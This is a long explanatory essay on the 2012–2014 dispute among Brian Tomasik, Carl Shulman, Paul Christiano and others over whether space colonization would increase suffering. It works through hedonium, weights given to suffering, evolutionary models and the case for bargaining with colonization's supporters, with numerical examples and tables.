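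The factor of a thousand overstates the advantage, because humanity has to survive to create utilitronium. Suppose an ordinary future is worth 1, a future with utilitronium is worth 1,001, and survivors have a 10 percent chance of creating it. Survival is then worth 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101 on average. If survival is 90 percent likely, raising the survivors' chance of creating utilitronium by one percentage point would be worth about nine times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point. This substantial advantage could still disappear if values were more than nine times as hard to change as the risk of extinction.

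Someone with Tomasik's values has another reason to try to improve the future, because making colonists more humane would probably help even if he was wrong about whether colonization increases suffering. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) considers extinction and astronomical suffering together partly because measures against one risk may increase another. Improving values seems less likely to create that conflict, although values can also change in unintended ways.

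### From opposition to mixed feelings

Tomasik's conclusion leaves open whether suffering reducers should merely decline to help prevent extinction or actively oppose those who do. Arepo complained in the thread that Tomasik was moving "much too freely" between the two positions, which Arepo said are very different because nobody has reason to bargain with a person who is only neutral.

The thread came from a private strategy forum for negative and negative-leaning utilitarians. Two members, Adriano Mannino and Lukas Gloor, had worried that recruiting people to effective altruism might do harm by creating more supporters of work to reduce extinction risk. Mannino added that even talking about future suffering might have this effect, if listeners decided that a good future in space was worth the risk. Tomasik thought this less likely. He said that people who read *1984* want to avoid its technology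 and don't start dreaming of good uses for it.

His answer was to look for recruits among people who already worked on extinction risk or read LessWrong, since they couldn't become new supporters. He thought it quite feasible to change the minds of 3 percent of them, and conceivable to persuade a quarter. He joked about hiding under a rock for a few years until he had worked out what to think. *Omelas and Space Colonization*, a companion essay from 2013 on Reducing Suffering, uses a passage from Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" in which a blissful descendant asks today's readers for help. The essay contrasts this passage with the warning that more computing power means more ability to create suffering.

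By 6 April Tomasik described his view of extinction-risk work as "mixed feelings". In the abstract of the April 2015 essay, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he recommends reducing future suffering "without opposing others' spacefaring dreams". In the current copy, he asks for stronger safety measures in exchange. The softer tone reflects a change of strategy, which Shulman encouraged, more than a change of forecast, since Tomasik still expects colonization to increase suffering.

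### What the percentages measured

Tomasik appears to have become slightly more hopeful, since his forecast was 75 percent in March 2013 and is 70 percent in the current copy. But he gave several estimates within one week that March, and they concerned different claims.

| Date | Claim | Tomasik's probability |
|---|---|---|
| By 19 March 2013 | Colonization would be bad on balance, other things being equal | about 70 percent |
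| 22 March 2013 | Even negative utilitarians should support reducing extinction risk | about 25–30 percent |
| 24 March 2013 | Colonization will cause more suffering than it reduces | about 75 percent |
| Copy updated in July 2019 | The same, leaving compromise with other groups aside | about 70 percent |

His later estimate of 70 percent matches one he gave five days before he estimated 75 percent. A five-point difference between such guesses is too small to show that he had changed his mind.

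None of the figures comes from a model or a survey. When a friend asked Tomasik to break down the 75 percent, he answered with the comparison of benefits and harms but gave no probabilities for its parts. The number reflects how convincing he found that comparison as a whole. It also doesn't measure how good or bad the outcomes would be. For example, a 70 percent chance of −1 and a 30 percent chance of +1 average −0.4, but if the good outcome is worth +5, the average is +0.8.

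In the current copy, Tomasik explains that the 70 percent figure covers only suffering, not happiness, which he thinks colonization would plausibly increase too. A future with a trillion times as much happiness as today and twice as much suffering would confirm the forecast. A classical utilitarian could accept the 70 percent, or a much higher figure, and still want humanity to colonize space.

Tomasik once asked other people to estimate the probability that colonization "will cause net suffering", by which he meant more suffering than it prevents. A classical utilitarian took the phrase to mean more suffering than happiness and answered 1 percent, but said that he would give 99 percent under Tomasik's meaning. The utilitarian later disowned both numbers, and Tomasik reworded the question.

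Kruus, in *Axiological Cluelessness*, argues that we may know little or nothing about whether the long-term future is good on balance, and examines how much of the case for reducing existential risk still holds if so. Tomasik later gave a similarly uncertain answer using the amounts of happiness and suffering that a typical classical utilitarian would assign. He put the probability that colonization would create more suffering than happiness slightly below 50 percent. He added that a few unlikely but extreme futures might determine the expected value, and that the very good ones were plausibly more likely than the very bad.

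## The dispute over whether the future will be good, 2012–2013

On 8 December 2012, Carl Shulman posted a long rebuttal in the Felicifia thread where Tomasik had just argued that preventing human extinction might be bad. Tomasik replied the same day and added a note about the rebuttal near the top of his own post. He wrote that Shulman had made him more hopeful about the future by the standards of people who mind burning at the stake less than he does. But he thought most of Shulman's points made no difference to a negative or negative-leaning utilitarian.

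Shulman had already made much of the case for optimism in two blog posts earlier that year, and Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, added another argument in February 2013. Both mainly disputed Tomasik's forecast of how much happiness and suffering there would be. Tomasik's answer was mainly about how to weigh one against the other, so both sides could be right.

### Happiness made on purpose

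In most of Tomasik's scenarios, suffering is a by-product of some other goal. For example, settlers who want forests also end up with starving fish, or an AI simulates frightened soldiers to improve a battle plan. Shulman asked how much such by-products would matter if some people used their computers to deliberately create happiness.

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, used the word "hedonium" for computing hardware optimized to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for its counterpart in pain. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry credits him with introducing the first term. Animals and ordinary computers do many things besides feel, so he expected them to produce far less pleasure or pain from the same energy. A classical utilitarian could then ignore them and estimate the value of a settled galaxy as

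*h* × *H* − *d* × *D*,

where *h* and *d* are the amounts of energy that people will probably spend on hedonium and dolorium, and *H* and *D* are the pleasure and pain that each produces per unit of energy. Shulman saw no reason for *H* and *D* to differ. If they are equal, the galaxy is good on balance as long as it has more hedonium than dolorium. He thought "even quite weak benevolence" would be enough to ensure this, as would the selfishness of people who turned themselves into hedonium. Pearce had relied on the same slight kindness when he argued that people would pay to end suffering in nature.

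Suppose a civilization spends 1 percent of its energy on hedonium, 0.01 percent on dolorium and the rest on other computing, which on balance involves one unit of suffering per unit of energy. If hedonium and dolorium are *k* times as intense as the other computing, the total for every 100 units of energy is about

(1 − 0.01) × *k* − 99.

With *k* at 1,000, the total is about +891, even though the civilization spends 99 percent of its energy on things that cause suffering. With *k* at 50, the total is about −50. Shulman's conclusion therefore requires designed happiness to be both much more intense than accidental suffering and more common than designed suffering. The value of *k* is a guess, because nobody has made any hedonium.

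### Is pain easier to make than pleasure?

In people's experience, the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures, which Shulman explained by evolution. An animal that dies loses all its future chances to reproduce, whereas a single act of sex adds only a little to its reproductive success, so natural selection made deadly injury hurt more than orgasm pleases. An engineer designing hedonium would have no reason to copy that imbalance.

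Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, objected in the comments that minds might have more ways to feel bad than good, just as a body has far more ways to be dead than healthy. Gwern also argued that stimulating nerves easily causes horrific pain, while pleasure seems hard to cause. Shulman replied that animals feel pain when their bodies malfunction because evolution linked the two, and that artificial minds needn't have that link. His reply removes a reason to think that pain is easier to produce, but it doesn't show that pleasure is equally easy.

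In a reply to the post, Knutsson (2017) pointed out that Shulman compared only finished hardware, and that hardware for pain may be easier to create or take fewer resources than hardware for pleasure. This difference would matter little if designers could solve the problem once and copy the solution across a galaxy, but it would matter more if every copy of the hardware for pleasure took more resources to build.

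The Center for Reducing Suffering questions whether the best pleasure can be as intense as the worst suffering. If people mainly want to satisfy needs and escape discomfort, there may be no pleasure greater than perfect contentment. On this view, no amount of hedonium could make up for dolorium. Measuring brains might not settle the matter, because people would still disagree about which measurements show that one experience is as good as another is bad.

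Hedonic Treader accepted the symmetry but expected the amounts of hedonium and dolorium to rise and fall together. If a powerful group wanted hedonium, its rivals could extort resources from it by threatening to make dolorium. If no powerful group cared about pleasure or pain, few people would have a reason to make hedonium or dolorium. Another reader asked whether threats of extreme torture would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. Threatened suffering occurs only if someone carries out the threat, so a world with many threats could still contain much more hedonium than dolorium.

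### Can kind colonists keep up?

Bostrom had warned that competition might eliminate whatever makes life valuable, and Tomasik had made this fear a premise of his essay. In September 2012, Shulman responded in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* with a story about two civilizations (Shulman, 2012). The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The two civilizations start near each other at about the same time, and no one else is within reach.

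Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would capture almost as much space as the Locusts, because they could also expand at full speed and wait until the race was over to create happy people. Their self-copying probes would need to carry instructions for doing this, but these might add only one part in a billion to the vast store of technical and astronomical data that a probe already needs. Since the data make up a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman supposed that the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by a hundredth of a light year, which is much less than the distance between neighbouring stars.

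Over an unlimited distance, even that tiny handicap would let the Locusts surround their rivals. But the universe is expanding, so probes can reach only galaxies within a few billion light years. Shulman also thought the Eudaimonians could keep their values during the journey, because computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors that would become mutations in an animal.

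The economist Robin Hanson had described how colonists might "burn the cosmic commons" by using up whole star systems to travel slightly faster. He agreed in the comments that patient colonists could compete in the way Shulman described, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. A more sceptical reader asked who would pay to send happiness to distant stars, and worried that the probes themselves might suffer. Shulman answered that launching probes takes a huge effort, and that people would find it hard to get excited about creating Locusts. He added that probes must carry mostly engines, fuel and shielding, leaving little room for computers that might suffer. The reader eventually admitted to having been "at least somewhat too pessimistic".

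Shulman showed that competition needn't eliminate colonists who want to create happiness, but the same reasoning applies to colonists who want to create suffering, or who want animals on every planet and don't mind what happens to the animals. What fills the galaxy would then depend on the values people start with.

### Patience and altruism

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) also denied that natural selection must favour selfishness. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. Both have reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves first. If the altruist stopped early to make people happy, the egoist would take everything else.

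Christiano gave two reasons why evolution hasn't worked like this so far. Animals rarely plan far ahead, so they multiply only if they have drives to do so. And parents can't copy their values exactly into their children. Foundations have a similar problem, because the staff they hire gradually pull them back towards the values of the general population. Machines might be able to plan over long periods and pass on their values intact. If so, Christiano expected selection to favour patience, much as patient investors end up with most of the money.

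He thought this would favour altruists, because most selfish wishes concern the near future, while wishes for the distant future are mostly moral. He expected a future based on everyone's long-term wishes to be, by his own values, perhaps ten times worse than his ideal, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals.

*Why might the future be good?* begins with two ways a good future might come about. In one, people who want good lives for themselves bargain and create a pleasant world. In the other, altruists use their influence to create one. Christiano put more weight on the second because selfish people have little reason to create large numbers of new people, or to make sure that those people are happy. He thought altruists might produce most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1 percent of its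 resources because, as in Shulman's case for hedonium, people who try to create value create far more of it than people who do so by accident.

A reader asked whether people could build machines with stable values before competition changed those values, and whether such machines could survive against less carefully designed ones. Christiano put the probability that people would manage the transition to machine intelligence between 50 and 90 percent. He acknowledged that his argument about the long run didn't address how values might change during that transition.

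Patience isn't the same as kindness, however. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists have also had long-term plans for the world. He models how groups spread with an equation from evolutionary game theory,

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ × (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*),

where *x*ᵢ is the group's share of the population, *f*ᵢ is the rate at which it spreads and *f̄* is the average rate for everyone. A group grows whenever it spreads faster than average. If people who share Christiano's values start at 1 percent and spread at a rate of 1.5, against a rate of 1 for everyone else, they are about 60 percent of the population after ten periods. Crawford then adds a group of fanatics who start at 0.2 percent and spread at a rate of 1.8. With these rates, the shares change as follows.

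| Periods | Share Christiano's values | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | under 1% |

Crawford finds it implausible that either fanatics or people with Christiano's values would always spread faster. Fanatics have spread rapidly in frightening times, but they may be worse at cooperating with others or at predicting the results of their actions. He concludes that nobody has a sound way to assign a precise probability to the future being good. His model doesn't undermine Christiano's point about selfishness, but it shows that a victory for people who care about the distant future could still be terrible.

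### The exchange on LessWrong

In 2013, some of the same people discussed Tomasik's companion essay "Omelas and Space Colonization" on LessWrong. Tomasik, Pearce and the philosopher Nick Beckstead took part. The essay's title alludes to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a happy city that depends on the misery of one child.

The discussion began with a comment that settling space would inevitably create miserable lives, probably in astronomical numbers, and that people could disagree about how many happy lives would make up for them. A second commenter replied that a superintelligent singleton could guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living, and that space could be worth settling even without creating new people, because those already alive could use its energy to live much longer. The first commenter answered that nobody can guarantee a singleton or its kindness, and that the expected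 outcome still includes astronomical numbers of tortured lives, even if some futures avoid them.

Another participant then reported that even Tomasik expected the future to hold 2 to 50 times as much happiness as suffering, if one traded them off at ordinary rates. Tomasik agreed that the range seemed reasonable but called the ordinary rates "insane", giving the example of accepting a minute of medieval torture in return for a few days or weeks of good life. He said that at his own rate the future was almost guaranteed to be bad in expectation.

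Somebody objected that by "insane" Tomasik meant only that other people's rates differed from his, since he admitted having no reason to favour his own. Pearce, by contrast, claims to have reasons. The participants disagreed about Pearce's view. One said he thought no amount of pleasure could outweigh pains above a certain intensity, while another recalled that he wouldn't accept even small pains in return for vast happiness.

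They also disagreed about what rates people ordinarily have. One commenter suspected that people come closer to Tomasik when they make choices for others. Another gave counterexamples. People don't usually put down a pet that has a painful but treatable injury, or campaign against birth because labour hurts. They choose to have children whose lives will contain some pain, and they don't regard one case of torture as worse than many deaths. The last example is the most relevant, because the others mostly involve pain much milder than torture, but none of them shows what rate people ought to have.

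Pearce asked whether utilitarians of different kinds could still agree on a policy for the cosmos. Negative utilitarians wouldn't object to any experience that was at least neutral, and preference utilitarians might accept happier minds if the change was safe. Classical utilitarians could fill the rest of the reachable universe with hedonium, and the others would be indifferent. Pearce wondered whether this was too optimistic. The plan would require strict control over a very large region, since any suffering created in the process would violate the agreement.

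### When the forecast matters

Tomasik's range of 2 to 50 makes it possible to separate the two disagreements. Suppose a future contains ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering, measured at ordinary rates. Someone who gives suffering five times its ordinary weight values that future at 10 − 5 = +5. At a weight of ten, its value is zero, and at twenty it is 10 − 20 = −10. The table gives the same calculation for both ends of the range.

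| Weight given to suffering | 2 times as much happiness | 10 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary rate) | +1 | +9 | +49 |
| 5 | −3 | +5 | +45 |
| 20 | −18 | −10 | +30 |
| 100 | −98 | −90 | −50 |
| 1,000,000 | −999,998 | −999,990 | −999,950 |

People disagree about the facts when they choose different columns, and about morality when they choose different rows. A better forecast could change the answer only for people whose weight is between 2 and 50, because for everyone else the answer is the same throughout Tomasik's range.

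Tomasik was far outside that band. He wanted thousands of happy years in return for a minute of burning at the stake. If that meant three thousand years, and an ordinary person would accept a week of good life for the same minute, he gave such suffering about 150,000 times the ordinary weight. To convince him that the future would be good, Shulman would have had to persuade him that happiness would exceed suffering by more than that factor, but Tomasik expected the two to be within a few orders of magnitude of each other.

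This closeness applied only to expected amounts, and he thought the actual future could easily contain far more suffering than happiness. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and an 80 percent chance of 1 unit of happiness and 2 of suffering. Expected happiness is then 20.8 and expected suffering 1.8, a ratio of nearly 12, even though there is an 80 percent chance that suffering exceeds happiness. A classical utilitarian who maximizes expected value would take that gamble, but could reasonably want to improve the odds first, as Tomasik advised.

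Shulman didn't think people would keep such extreme weights if they had more experience. In the comments on his post about hedonium, a reader said that torture would still matter more even if designed pleasure were equally intense. Shulman answered that people have felt severe pain but nothing like the pleasure of hedonium, so anyone who had experienced both would probably give less priority to preventing suffering. Nobody can test this prediction yet, and it could be wrong, because a person might feel the most intense pleasure and still refuse to have someone tortured for it.

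Somebody who is unsure how much weight to give suffering relative to happiness can't simply average the possible weights, because the result depends on which unit is held fixed. Suppose you think weights of 1 and 1,000,000 are equally likely. If you fix the value of a unit of happiness, a unit of suffering is worth about 500,000 times as much on average. If you fix the value of a unit of suffering instead, a unit of happiness is worth about half as much on average, so the weight is only about 2. The first result supports Tomasik's view of the future, while the second is at the bottom of the range where forecasts matter.

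Some of Shulman's evidence should still have mattered to a negative utilitarian. In his first sketch of bad futures, Tomasik had recorded Shulman's remark that humane people could avoid suffering subroutines if competition didn't force them to use them. While discussing the Eudaimonians, Shulman also predicted that concern about cruelty would keep growing, helped by meat grown from cells. He suggested that entertainment simulations could use "perfect actor" programs that enjoyed pretending to be in pain. Predictions like these reduce the expected amount of suffering, which is good news however much weight one gives suffering relative to happiness. But he also expected a passionate minority to make up for unpleasant simulations by creating hedonium, which wouldn't reassure someone who thinks happiness can't make up for torture.

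### Later arguments about survival

The dispute continued along much the same lines in 2018, when Brauner and Grosse-Holz defended work on extinction risk. One argument for optimism relies on people's laziness rather than their kindness. It holds that people rarely want others to suffer and cause suffering mostly when it saves them effort. If the most efficient technologies involve no suffering, and preventing what remains becomes easier, even lazy people will cause less of it.

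Farming fits this view poorly. The United States kills about ten billion farmed land animals a year, or roughly 30 for each inhabitant. Cell-grown meat may eventually become cheaper than farmed meat, but until then efficiency and animal welfare often conflict. Tomasik worried that the most efficient computer programs might likewise contain suffering subroutines.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, observes that efforts to secure a long, happy future also make a long, miserable one more likely, because they may succeed in making the future long without making it happy. For example, if two-thirds of the futures in which humanity survives are happy and the rest miserable, reducing the risk of extinction by three percentage points adds two points to the probability of a happy future and one point to the probability of a miserable one. Whether this is an improvement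 again depends on how bad the miserable futures are and how much weight one gives them.

Others doubt that good and bad futures are equally easy to create. Somebody who values more than pleasure may think a good life needs freedom, friendship and variety together, whereas pain alone can make a life terrible. They might see little value in a galaxy of hedonium but still consider a galaxy of dolorium a catastrophe, so for them Shulman's comparison of the two isn't enough to show that good futures are as easy to create as bad ones.

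In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that a very good future, which he calls "eutopia", is fragile, and considers treating a future's value as the product of several factors. If there are ten factors and each is at half its best level, the future has only 1/1,024 of its potential value, which seems to leave an enormous amount to gain by improving it. Shulman has objected that if value is so fragile, any intervention will leave many other factors wrong and the result will still be very poor. Correcting one of the ten factors raises the value only to 1/512 of its potential. With just two factors at half their best level, correcting one would raise the value from a quarter to a half, a gain 256 times as large.

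A product of factors between zero and one also can't be negative. In that simple model, a future that goes wrong is worth close to nothing, like an empty universe. A classical utilitarian would consider an empty universe a great loss, but a strict negative utilitarian would consider it no loss. To represent the futures Tomasik feared, the model would need a separate term for suffering, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give it.

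## From opposing space colonization to bargaining with its supporters, 2012–2014

Tomasik disagreed with the optimists mainly about how much happiness could make up for suffering, so better forecasts were unlikely to settle the dispute. In March 2013 he wrote that if he had to choose right then, he would press a button to prevent humanity's descendants from colonizing the galaxy. But he also wanted suffering reducers to stay friends with people who hoped for colonization, and over the next year he worked out a case for bargaining with them. He credits Shulman with persuading him of this idea, which he resisted at first.

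Tomasik expected somebody to keep developing the technology for space colonization whatever its opponents did, and thought that only extreme measures could prevent this. He reasoned that those who kept developing it would gain most of the world's power, so the people in charge would tend to be people who wanted to settle space. Suffering reducers could oppose them, with a tiny chance of complete victory, or accept colonization and ask for safeguards in return.

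### A deal over cruel simulations

Some invented figures show how both sides could gain from a compromise. Suppose a campaign against colonization has a 2 percent chance of stopping it. Without a compromise, colonizers who succeed get a future worth 100 by their own values and cause 100 units of suffering. If they gave up cruel simulations and instead ran slightly less efficient programs that can't suffer, they would get 99 and cause 60 units.

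| | Value to colonizers | Suffering |
|---|---|---|
| No colonization | 0 | 0 |
| Colonization without safeguards | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict (2 percent chance of no colonization, otherwise no safeguards) | 98 | 98 |
| Deal (colonization with safeguards) | 99 | 60 |

The colonizers give up 1 percent of what they want in order to remove a 2 percent risk of losing everything. The suffering reducers give up a 2 percent chance of preventing all the suffering and prevent 40 percent of it instead. They gain even if the colonizers will probably cheat. If the colonizers keep their promise with probability *k*, the expected suffering is 100 − 40*k*, which is below the 98 expected without a deal whenever *k* is above 5 percent.

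A deal also protects suffering reducers against their own mistakes. Tomasik thought there was about a 30 percent chance that technological development would prevent more suffering than it caused, in which case stopping it would be a disaster by his own values.

Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes a smaller exchange of the same kind. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, and Victoria cares much more about animals than about poverty. Paul stops eating meat, and in return Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to charities that fight poverty. The trade roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering and lets Paul direct several hundred dollars a year to a cause he values, without requiring either to adopt the other's views.

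### Where the gains come from

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems with all the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would remove most wild habitats. Each side has a 50 percent chance of building the first artificial general intelligence and imposing its values everywhere. If victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side.

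But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. The welfarists could remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with insects that the large animals don't need, and keep some of every species. They could also build robot animals that don't suffer when eaten. Tomasik supposes that each side would then be guaranteed about 60.

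This works because what matters most to one side matters less to the other. If one faction wanted only paperclips and another only staples, and neither disliked risk, they would gain nothing by dividing the universe in proportion to their chances of winning instead of gambling for all of it. Shulman pointed out that dislike of risk makes cooperation more attractive. An egoist who mainly wants one immortal copy of herself would much prefer a guaranteed small share of the universe to a tiny chance of owning it all.

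Some agents would rather fight than compromise. Someone who thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size would get only a quarter of the maximum value from half the universe's matter, but an even chance of getting all the matter would have an expected value of half the maximum. Tomasik thought such agents were rare. He was also concerned about "sacred values", which people become less willing to compromise on when someone offers them money. People will sometimes trade one sacred value for another, so a colonizer might do better to offer a strict negative utilitarian a ban on torture than a research budget.

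### What can a tiny group offer?

The side with more power gets more in any such bargain. Tomasik admits that this amounts to "might makes right" and sees no way around it. To work out how much a weaker side might get, he uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. If the welfarists get *x*, Tomasik supposes that the ecologists can get

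100 − *x*²/100.

On this curve, a side loses very little by making a small concession. Raising the welfarists from 0 to 10 takes 1 point from the ecologists, while raising them from 80 to 90 takes 17. If the welfarists have a 20 percent chance of winning, they get about 33 points and the ecologists about 89. Tomasik, who tried only even numbers, put the result at around 34 and 88. The same formula also works for much weaker groups.

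| Welfarists' chance of winning | Welfarists, fighting | Welfarists, bargaining | Ecologists, fighting | Ecologists, bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 20 | 33 | 80 | 89 |
| 1 percent | 1 | 6.1 | 99 | 99.6 |
| 0.01 percent | 0.01 | 0.58 | 99.99 | 99.997 |

A group with one chance in ten thousand multiplies its expected result by 58, but the stronger side gains less than a hundredth of a point and may not think negotiating is worthwhile. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), Tomasik acknowledges that the burden of negotiating and checking commitments can exceed the benefits of a small trade. The result also depends on the first concessions requiring almost no sacrifice. In the colonization example, if the campaign's chance of success were 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent, the colonizers would expect 99.9 points from conflict and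 would reject safeguards that lowered their result by a whole point.

In 2013 the suffering reducers were a few people with websites, so supporters of space colonization had little reason to bargain with them. Tomasik thought the movement to help wild animals could grow considerably, and he didn't want it to accept a poor deal too early. He compared it to a start-up deciding when to sell, and noted that waiting can go wrong. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. The risk was similar for suffering reducers, because somebody else might determine the future before they were strong enough to bargain.

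Suffering reducers could also offer collaboration. Tomasik wanted to work with colonization supporters on predicting what might happen in space, and expected them to take a friend's concerns more seriously. Vinding (2020) adds in *Why altruists should be cooperative* that most people would support preventing intense suffering if they had to give up almost nothing to do it. Appealing to this goodwill may be the best hope for a tiny group, but it relies more on persuasion than on trade. If colonizers would have banned cruel simulations anyway, suffering reducers gain nothing by offering something in exchange for the ban. Tomasik recognized that it can be hard to tell a real concession from something the other side already planned to do.

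### Who would sign?

No one could make a deal on behalf of all supporters or all opponents of space colonization, and the people who will control colonization may not have been born yet. Tomasik therefore looked for smaller deals that existing groups could make, such as an agreement to cancel opposing donations. If supporters and opponents each planned to spend $100,000 working against the other, they could instead give the $200,000 to a project they both liked.

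Ord had proposed this in 2008 for charities on opposite sides of the debates over gun control and abortion, but Tomasik had never heard of an organization that did it, and he suggested several reasons. Each side may think its own dollars achieve more, so they can't agree on a ratio. The charities' work may not cancel exactly, since Planned Parenthood, for example, both lobbies and provides medical services. People may also donate partly to show which side they are on, which a cancelled donation doesn't do.

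These are serious obstacles, given that the groups involved are large, well organized and familiar with each other. Tomasik could point to many compromises in legislation, business and diplomacy, but the parties there usually have recognized representatives and can enforce their agreements.

### Why keep a promise?

Tomasik's answer to the problem of cheating was that the two sides would deal with each other repeatedly. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Tomasik's example is a university fair with two rival clubs, one promoting the text editor Emacs and the other Vi. An hour that either club spends organizing the fair brings both clubs 10 sign-ups each, while an hour spent on its own booth brings that club 15. Each club values each of its own sign-ups at 1 and each of its rival's at −½.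 The table lists the Emacs club's result first.

| | Vi club helps with the fair | Vi club works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs club helps with the fair | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs club works on its booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

At a single fair, each club does better by working on its booth. But suppose the fair takes place every year and a club that is let down once never helps again. A club that cheats at the start gets 20 the first year and 7.5 a year afterwards, while honest clubs get 10 every year. The totals are equal after five fairs, and the honest clubs are ahead from the sixth onwards.

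The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played this game repeatedly. The most successful programs were never the first to cheat, but they retaliated when the other side did. Tomasik advised suffering reducers to follow the same strategy by cooperating at first and stopping temporarily if colonizers showed no movement towards reducing suffering. He didn't say how much movement would be enough. He also warned that goodwill can fail, citing Barack Obama, who in his view repeatedly made concessions to Republicans and got nothing back.

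The clubs are a poor model of space colonization in two ways. They are equally strong, so each can punish the other, whereas colonizers would hardly notice if a few suffering reducers stopped cooperating. The fair also has no known last year, whereas colonizers no longer need anyone's goodwill once they have launched their probes or built an AI that controls the future. Tomasik conceded that the race to build the first such AI is a one-off dilemma, but replied that the competitors would make many smaller decisions along the way. Those decisions give people a reason to behave well before the race ends, but not to keep their promises after winning it.

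### Enforcement across galaxies

Checking whether parties were keeping a bargain would become much harder after colonization. Tomasik considers a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster. Delegates from the most distant regions would need 55 million years to arrive by radio, as digital copies, and their decisions would take as long to get back. In a trillion years they could complete about 10,000 rounds of talks, or fewer given the expansion of space. The delegates could send inspectors home to check compliance, but the inhabitants of a galaxy that was breaking the agreement might destroy the inspectors.

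He therefore thought it best for the factions to agree before anyone launched the first probes. They could divide space between them, or send the same mixture of values to every galaxy, so that people in each could keep one another in check. A lasting agreement would also require minds that kept their goals for billions of years while they continued to learn, which he considered very difficult. The error-correcting probes that Shulman described would protect a written agreement from accidental changes, but not from someone who wanted to break it.

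Tomasik (2013), in *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, suggests relying on changed feelings instead of contracts. If two equally powerful sides came to care as much about each other's goals as their own, they would choose roughly the policy they would have bargained for, and nobody would need to enforce it. He thinks religious tolerance in Europe may have developed partly this way, after long and destructive wars. Each side would agree to the change in advance only if the new mix of goals reflected its power, so a very small group could expect little from the method unless its concerns proved unusually persuasive.

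He also recommended democracy, the rule of law, trade and greater openness, since people cheat less when others can see what they do. More surveillance and stronger governments would make bargains easier to enforce, but by preventing catastrophes they would probably also make colonization more likely, which could work against his other aims.

### The case against hostility and violence

Tomasik had another argument for restraint, which would hold even if nobody struck a deal. By March 2013 he was warning that suffering reducers must not become a despised group. He noted that Nazi atrocities made eugenics more taboo, and that opponents of technology's critics link them to the Unabomber. A few violent activists can likewise damage the reputation of everyone who campaigns for animals. Most people already want to prevent suffering, and Tomasik feared that antagonism could make them suspicious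 of anyone who talked about it. He concluded that cooperating was probably the only approach that would do more good than harm.

The danger is greater for a small group, because one person's actions can define it in public. An attack on a space or AI project would be unlikely to stop colonization, since other projects would continue, but it could give the colonizers a reason to ignore every warning about cruel simulations. Vinding adds that hatred and revenge may be among the main causes of astronomical suffering. If altruists provoke people who care little about animals or simulated minds, those people might harm those beings out of spite.

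Causing a catastrophe would be an even worse way to prevent colonization. Also in March 2013, Tomasik guessed that for every nuclear disaster that permanently ended technological progress, there would be about forty that civilization survived. The survivors might be more frightened, more aggressive and less humane, and their descendants could still colonize space. He soon became less convinced that this argument made ordinary work to reduce extinction risk harmless from his point of view. But if the ratio is roughly right, anyone who caused such a disaster to prevent future suffering would be far more likely to make the colonists crueller than to prevent colonization.

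### Strategy or principle?

Most of these reasons are strategic. Tomasik says that compromise makes sense even for someone who gives no weight to what the other side wants. He later wrote in an EA Forum comment that people who can't massacre their enemies have to find a way to make peace with them. Supporters of colonization might reasonably ask what would happen if the suffering reducers became strong enough not to need peace.

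Tomasik partly answered this by arguing that it is not acceptable to cheat in secret, because people might find out and a deceiver can give himself away without noticing. He thought it best to be a person who really wants to help other value systems, and admitted that "maybe there is a little bit of faith to it". He treated this as a weak rule, less strict than those against lying and stealing, that lapses when the other side causes serious harm without remorse. He supported it by pointing out that most cultures teach something like the Golden Rule, which they presumably wouldn't do if it led to failure. The Golden Rule's popularity is good evidence that it works among neighbours, but much weaker evidence that it would work for a single decision that could settle the future of the galaxy.

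Tomasik also gave reasons for being considerate that don't depend on who is stronger. People might have held their opponents' values if they had grown up differently, and might come to hold them after hearing new arguments. Caspar Oesterheld gives another reason in a section that cites his own 2017 work and so wasn't part of the 2014 text. If similar minds across a very large universe make similar choices, as Tomasik had supposed about aliens, then considerate people have evidence that distant agents with other values are being considerate too. This reason would apply even to someone who could cheat undetected, but it requires accepting a disputed theory of decision-making.

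### What later writers kept

Vinding defends cooperation but warns that people can be too accommodating, whether from conformity or fear of confrontation. He wants altruists to keep speaking up for victims of extreme suffering while looking for compromises. Nobody has measured how much cooperation is worth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* attempts a calculation, but its author calls the inputs "so noisy and arbitrary" that nobody should compare the result with ordinary estimates of what a charity achieves per dollar.

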